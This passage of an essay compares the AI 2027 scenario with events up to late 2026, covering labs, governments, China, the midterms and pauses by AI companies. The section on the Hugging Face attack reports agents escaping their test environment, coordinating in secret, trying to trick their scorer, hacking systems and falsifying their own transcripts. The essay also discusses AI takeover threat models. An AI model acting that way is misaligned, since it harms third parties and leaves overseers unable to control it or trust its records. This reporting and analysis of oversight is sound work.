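Kokotajlo thought that by the time people needed Buterin's defenses, only the AI they were defending against would be able to build them. In the "race" ending, nobody works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The leading AI could fund many worthwhile safety projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Even a friendly competitor would probably lose if it were six months behind. Kokotajlo said he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the takeoff. At least one of them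 would still need a trustworthy AI, though, and he expected that making it trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, answered that a six-month delay seemed fine, since an AI would need years to build the factories and weapons for a takeover. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that several untrustworthy AIs might cooperate and share what they gained.

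Much of this disagreement depends on how far ahead the leading company is, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors imagined. Buterin's defenses require a second strong AI controlled by someone else, and the "race" ending has no friendly one. His criticism therefore weakens the assumption that OpenBrain pulls away from its competitors much more than it weakens the scenario's claims about germs.

### Officials who are too passive, or too capable

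A reviewer in Inference Magazine objects that *AI 2027* treats countries other than the United States and China as "background extras", and calls this a "Bay Area bubble view". The reviewer expects companies to keep selling their best models to fund research, so foreign governments would have a fair idea of what AI could do. The reviewer also finds the American leaders implausibly reckless. In the "race" ending, they are jubilant at the chance to defeat China for good, but the reviewer thinks real leaders would be frightened, because a country that fears losing its nuclear deterrent might do something desperate.

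Other readers thought the scenario's officials were too good at their jobs. One found the White House's foresight hard to believe and the portrait of the administration oddly flattering. Kokotajlo replied that many people had misunderstood, and he was sorry the scenario hadn't made its point clear. Even in the "slowdown" ending, he said, the team had meant to show corporate lobbyists and chief executives capturing a bumbling government and pushing it around.

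The text partly supports both impressions. The president defers to tech executives and believes OpenBrain's assurance that its models are fully obedient. But by August 2027 his staff have planned for a rogue AI and studied how an arms control treaty might work, which suggests some competence. Kokotajlo's reply explains what the team was trying to do, but it isn't evidence that a real government would be so easy to capture.

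He also gave a more general reason for keeping the rest of the world in the background, telling the Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that AI becomes so important in the scenario that "the history of the world becomes the history of AI". That may be true after a takeoff, but it is less convincing for the years before one, when governments still have most of their usual powers and can decide whether a takeoff happens.

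Only the first part of AI 2027's predictions about the government can be checked so far. Scott Alexander wrote in his announcement of the scenario on Astral Codex Ten that the US government "wakes up in early 2027". The theft of Agent-2, the subpoenas and the joint committee come later, so nobody can yet say whether those predictions are right.

### The race for first place

OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months looks wrong so far. In his Senate testimony of 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo described two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, racing each other toward superintelligence. By then the AI Futures Project estimated that the leader was at most two months ahead.

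Google DeepMind has since made the race more crowded. The research firm SemiAnalysis had argued that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, citing departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor use of its compute. Tadepalli had also written DeepMind off, mainly because he assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic had better unreleased models that would keep them ahead. Then Google's Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon did extremely well on benchmarks. Six months earlier, Tadepalli writes, Google's public model had been far behind its competitors'.

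If AI were already speeding up research so much that the leaders couldn't be caught, DeepMind shouldn't have been able to catch up. Its published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. Tadepalli therefore takes DeepMind's return as evidence that help from AI doesn't yet determine which company leads.

The comparison covers only models that outsiders can use. Tadepalli thinks a gap between the companies' internal models probably remains. AI 2027 also has competitors catch up in public. In early 2026 of the scenario, several released models match OpenBrain's older one, while OpenBrain uses a better model in its own research. From outside, that world would look much like the real one at the end of 2026. Still, there is no sign of a single company in OpenBrain's position, and at least two companies are now within the three-month gap that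 Kokotajlo had said would make him more hopeful.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke out of their test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had set up a secret message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and wanted to trick the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked, although agents recognized that this was outside their assigned task.

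According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), two models took part in the breach, but an internal research model that the public had never used was mostly responsible. Kokotajlo and his co-authors had worried about dangerous internal models but hadn't foreseen an incident like this in 2026. In their January 2027 chapter, OpenBrain's safety team finds only that Agent-2 might be able to escape and hack other computers if it wanted to.

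They also expected a whistleblower to reveal the danger, but in reality the victim, Hugging Face, noticed it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week after its models first misbehaved to realize that they were behind the attack, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by then. An internal model can evidently attract outside attention without a leak if it does enough damage to someone else.

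METR sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research employee to investigate how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, but OpenAI limited them to the attack and the events immediately before it. The agents had also broken into part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and gained administrator access, but METR couldn't investigate that, earlier incidents during training, or OpenAI's response. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as METR's 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR hadn't seen OpenAI's account beforehand and didn't check its claims.

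Even within those limits, the investigators couldn't read all of the about 1,300 very long transcripts of what agents had thought and done, so they gave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The attackers had also learned to falsify their own records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small falsifications. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public report, although METR's private report had more than 100.

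METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, while Kokotajlo told the senators it was like inviting someone to Jurassic Park to investigate one death and refusing to discuss the other escaped dinosaurs. METR has a point, because OpenAI let outsiders read raw records that companies rarely share, and when they found gaps, it invited them back and provided more data. But METR depends on companies for this access, and it acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

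### Congress, China and the Paris Call

In *AI 2027*, Congress plays no noticeable role until October 2027, when it issues subpoenas in response to the leaked memo. In reality, the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack about a year earlier, in September 2026 (Solender and Curi, 2026, *Scoop*). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after OpenAI detected the behavior (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He also cited recent warnings that AI could threaten human survival (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Democrats questioned OpenAI too, as the title of ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) indicates.

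Hawley also chaired the hearing at which Kokotajlo testified. Kokotajlo told the senators there was about a 50 percent chance that AI would do the whole research process by the end of 2028. He said people at the companies would then be like a board of directors, relying on AI systems to explain what the rest of the company was doing. He recommended that OpenAI and Anthropic use perhaps 10 percent of their compute for AI research instead of about half, which would slow the race and leave more for customers and safety work.

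The scenario therefore failed to predict how early Congress would take an interest in AI, and how much of that interest would come from the president's own party. It may still be right that Congress is too poorly informed to stop a company. Hawley was asking OpenAI for facts two weeks after two long reports came out, and a letter with a deadline doesn't stop anyone from training a model. Lawmakers also have to divide their time between AI and other subjects. At a House roundtable on AI, described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, members raised AI's energy use and the administration's use of AI in the war with Iran. The remark about Iran fits the scenario's forecast that the military would rely more on AI in late 2026, but it is little evidence of how many contracts the Pentagon signed.

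For China, Kokotajlo and colleagues got the timing roughly right and much of the policy wrong. In their scenario, China's leader commits to AI in mid-2026 and starts nationalizing the research, and the best researchers move into a guarded compound next to a nuclear power plant. Xi Jinping did give the keynote address at the 2026 World AI Conference, but China's approach was almost the opposite of this isolation. Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion hosted at Stanford University, say Beijing used the event to offer other countries an alternative model of AI development. A new World AI Cooperation Organization is based in Shanghai, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model, Kimi K3, at what looked like a carefully chosen moment.

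*AI 2027* was more accurate about China's position in the race. It predicted that a shortage of advanced chips would hold China back, and Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says Chinese companies still have to manage scarce compute. *AI 2027* put China's leading company about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that the real American lead was also about six months.

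The scenario did not predict that China would try to protect its own technology. In it, Americans restrict exports and Chinese spies steal technology. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts anything already public through open-source releases or papers, so it is much less restrictive than a secret national project would be. China could still have begun such a project without announcing it, since nationalization in the scenario starts with companies sharing information and takes about a year.

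America's allies do nothing important in the scenario until October 2027, when European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). Other countries organized sooner than in the scenario, but so far the agreement supports its portrayal of them as unable to do much to restrain the leading companies.

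### Voters and company pauses

The late-2026 chapter includes a protest of 10,000 people in Washington but no election. In the real midterms that November, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI probably decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, groups that favored safety rules did well, and strong AI legislation became much more likely.

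Kokotajlo and his co-authors correctly predicted that AI would be unpopular, but by their own grading they overestimated how much the public would care about it. More importantly, their scenario gives voters no way to affect events before a takeoff. In it, members of the opposition party call for an end to AI development in October 2027. In reality, the opposition will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so it can hold hearings and issue subpoenas nine months before the scenario's leak. Any new law would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. It is too early to test whether this changes what the companies do.

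Companies have also shown more restraint than OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. *AI 2027* did not predict these pauses, since no company in it slows down voluntarily before the committee votes in October 2027.

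The pauses have been short. OpenAI's was still under way when Kokotajlo told the senators that the heads of the leading companies had agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" but hadn't meaningfully done so. He suggested judging whether companies are really slowing down by whether progress toward automated research slows too, rather than relying on anyone's good intentions. After Anthropic's announcement, his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

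The 14-day wait is more relevant to an in-house takeoff, because it delays using a new model to build the next one. Two weeks would matter far more to a company making a year of progress every week than to one producing a new model every few months. Anthropic hasn't had to keep the rule under that kind of pressure. The hardest choice in *AI 2027*, whether to stop using a valuable model on ambiguous evidence while a competitor is close behind, is also untested.

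### A scenario in which governments act

Governments matter much more in *AI 2040: Plan A* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the delay. AI becomes a major issue in the 2028 presidential election, and the United States and China make a deal in 2029.

Under the deal, companies may do new AI research only in data centers where inspectors from several countries can watch the work, and the companies must publish all of it. Data centers that serve customers stay private, but slow connections between their chips make them poor places to train models. Open research lets outside scientists look for dangers and prevents a regulator from quietly favoring one company. It also spreads the best methods, so dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

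The deal allows many more data centers, so if it collapsed, a renewed race could be much faster than the one it had stopped. Kokotajlo guessed on Lawfare that ten times as much compute would make research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it about ten times as fast. To prevent such a race, both governments would have switches that destroy the new data centers. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could build its centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

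The plan adopts much of what Buterin wanted, since it spreads power among many companies and no single AI is far ahead. The AI Futures Project also changed its forecast on its *AI 2040* website, where it no longer expects the winner of a race to have much of a lead. These are good answers to the charge that its members can imagine only one important company.

They do less to answer the charge that the team misjudges how governments behave. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes" that the government does what its authors recommend, and predicts only the plan's effects. Even Kokotajlo, the plan's lead advocate, evidently thinks it will probably not happen. His interviewer said that after the Hugging Face attack, Kokotajlo had raised his probability for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent and lowered that for an unrestrained race from 30 to 20 percent.

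One reader of the launch post thought the politics needed much more work. He wrote that politicians might not connect AI with China at all, and that if they came to fear the AI companies, the simplest promise to make to voters would be to take the companies over. The team's main options for the United States don't include a government takeover. Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, thought the team was reinforcing a harmful idea by presenting AI as a race with China, even in order to end the race. Kokotajlo said Ngo might be right.

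Kokotajlo also regretted that almost nothing important happens in American regulation in the scenario before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic rules would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely, because there is demand for them whatever China does. Three months later, the AI issues candidates ran on in the midterm campaign were jobs, electricity bills and children's chatbots, which lends his view some support.
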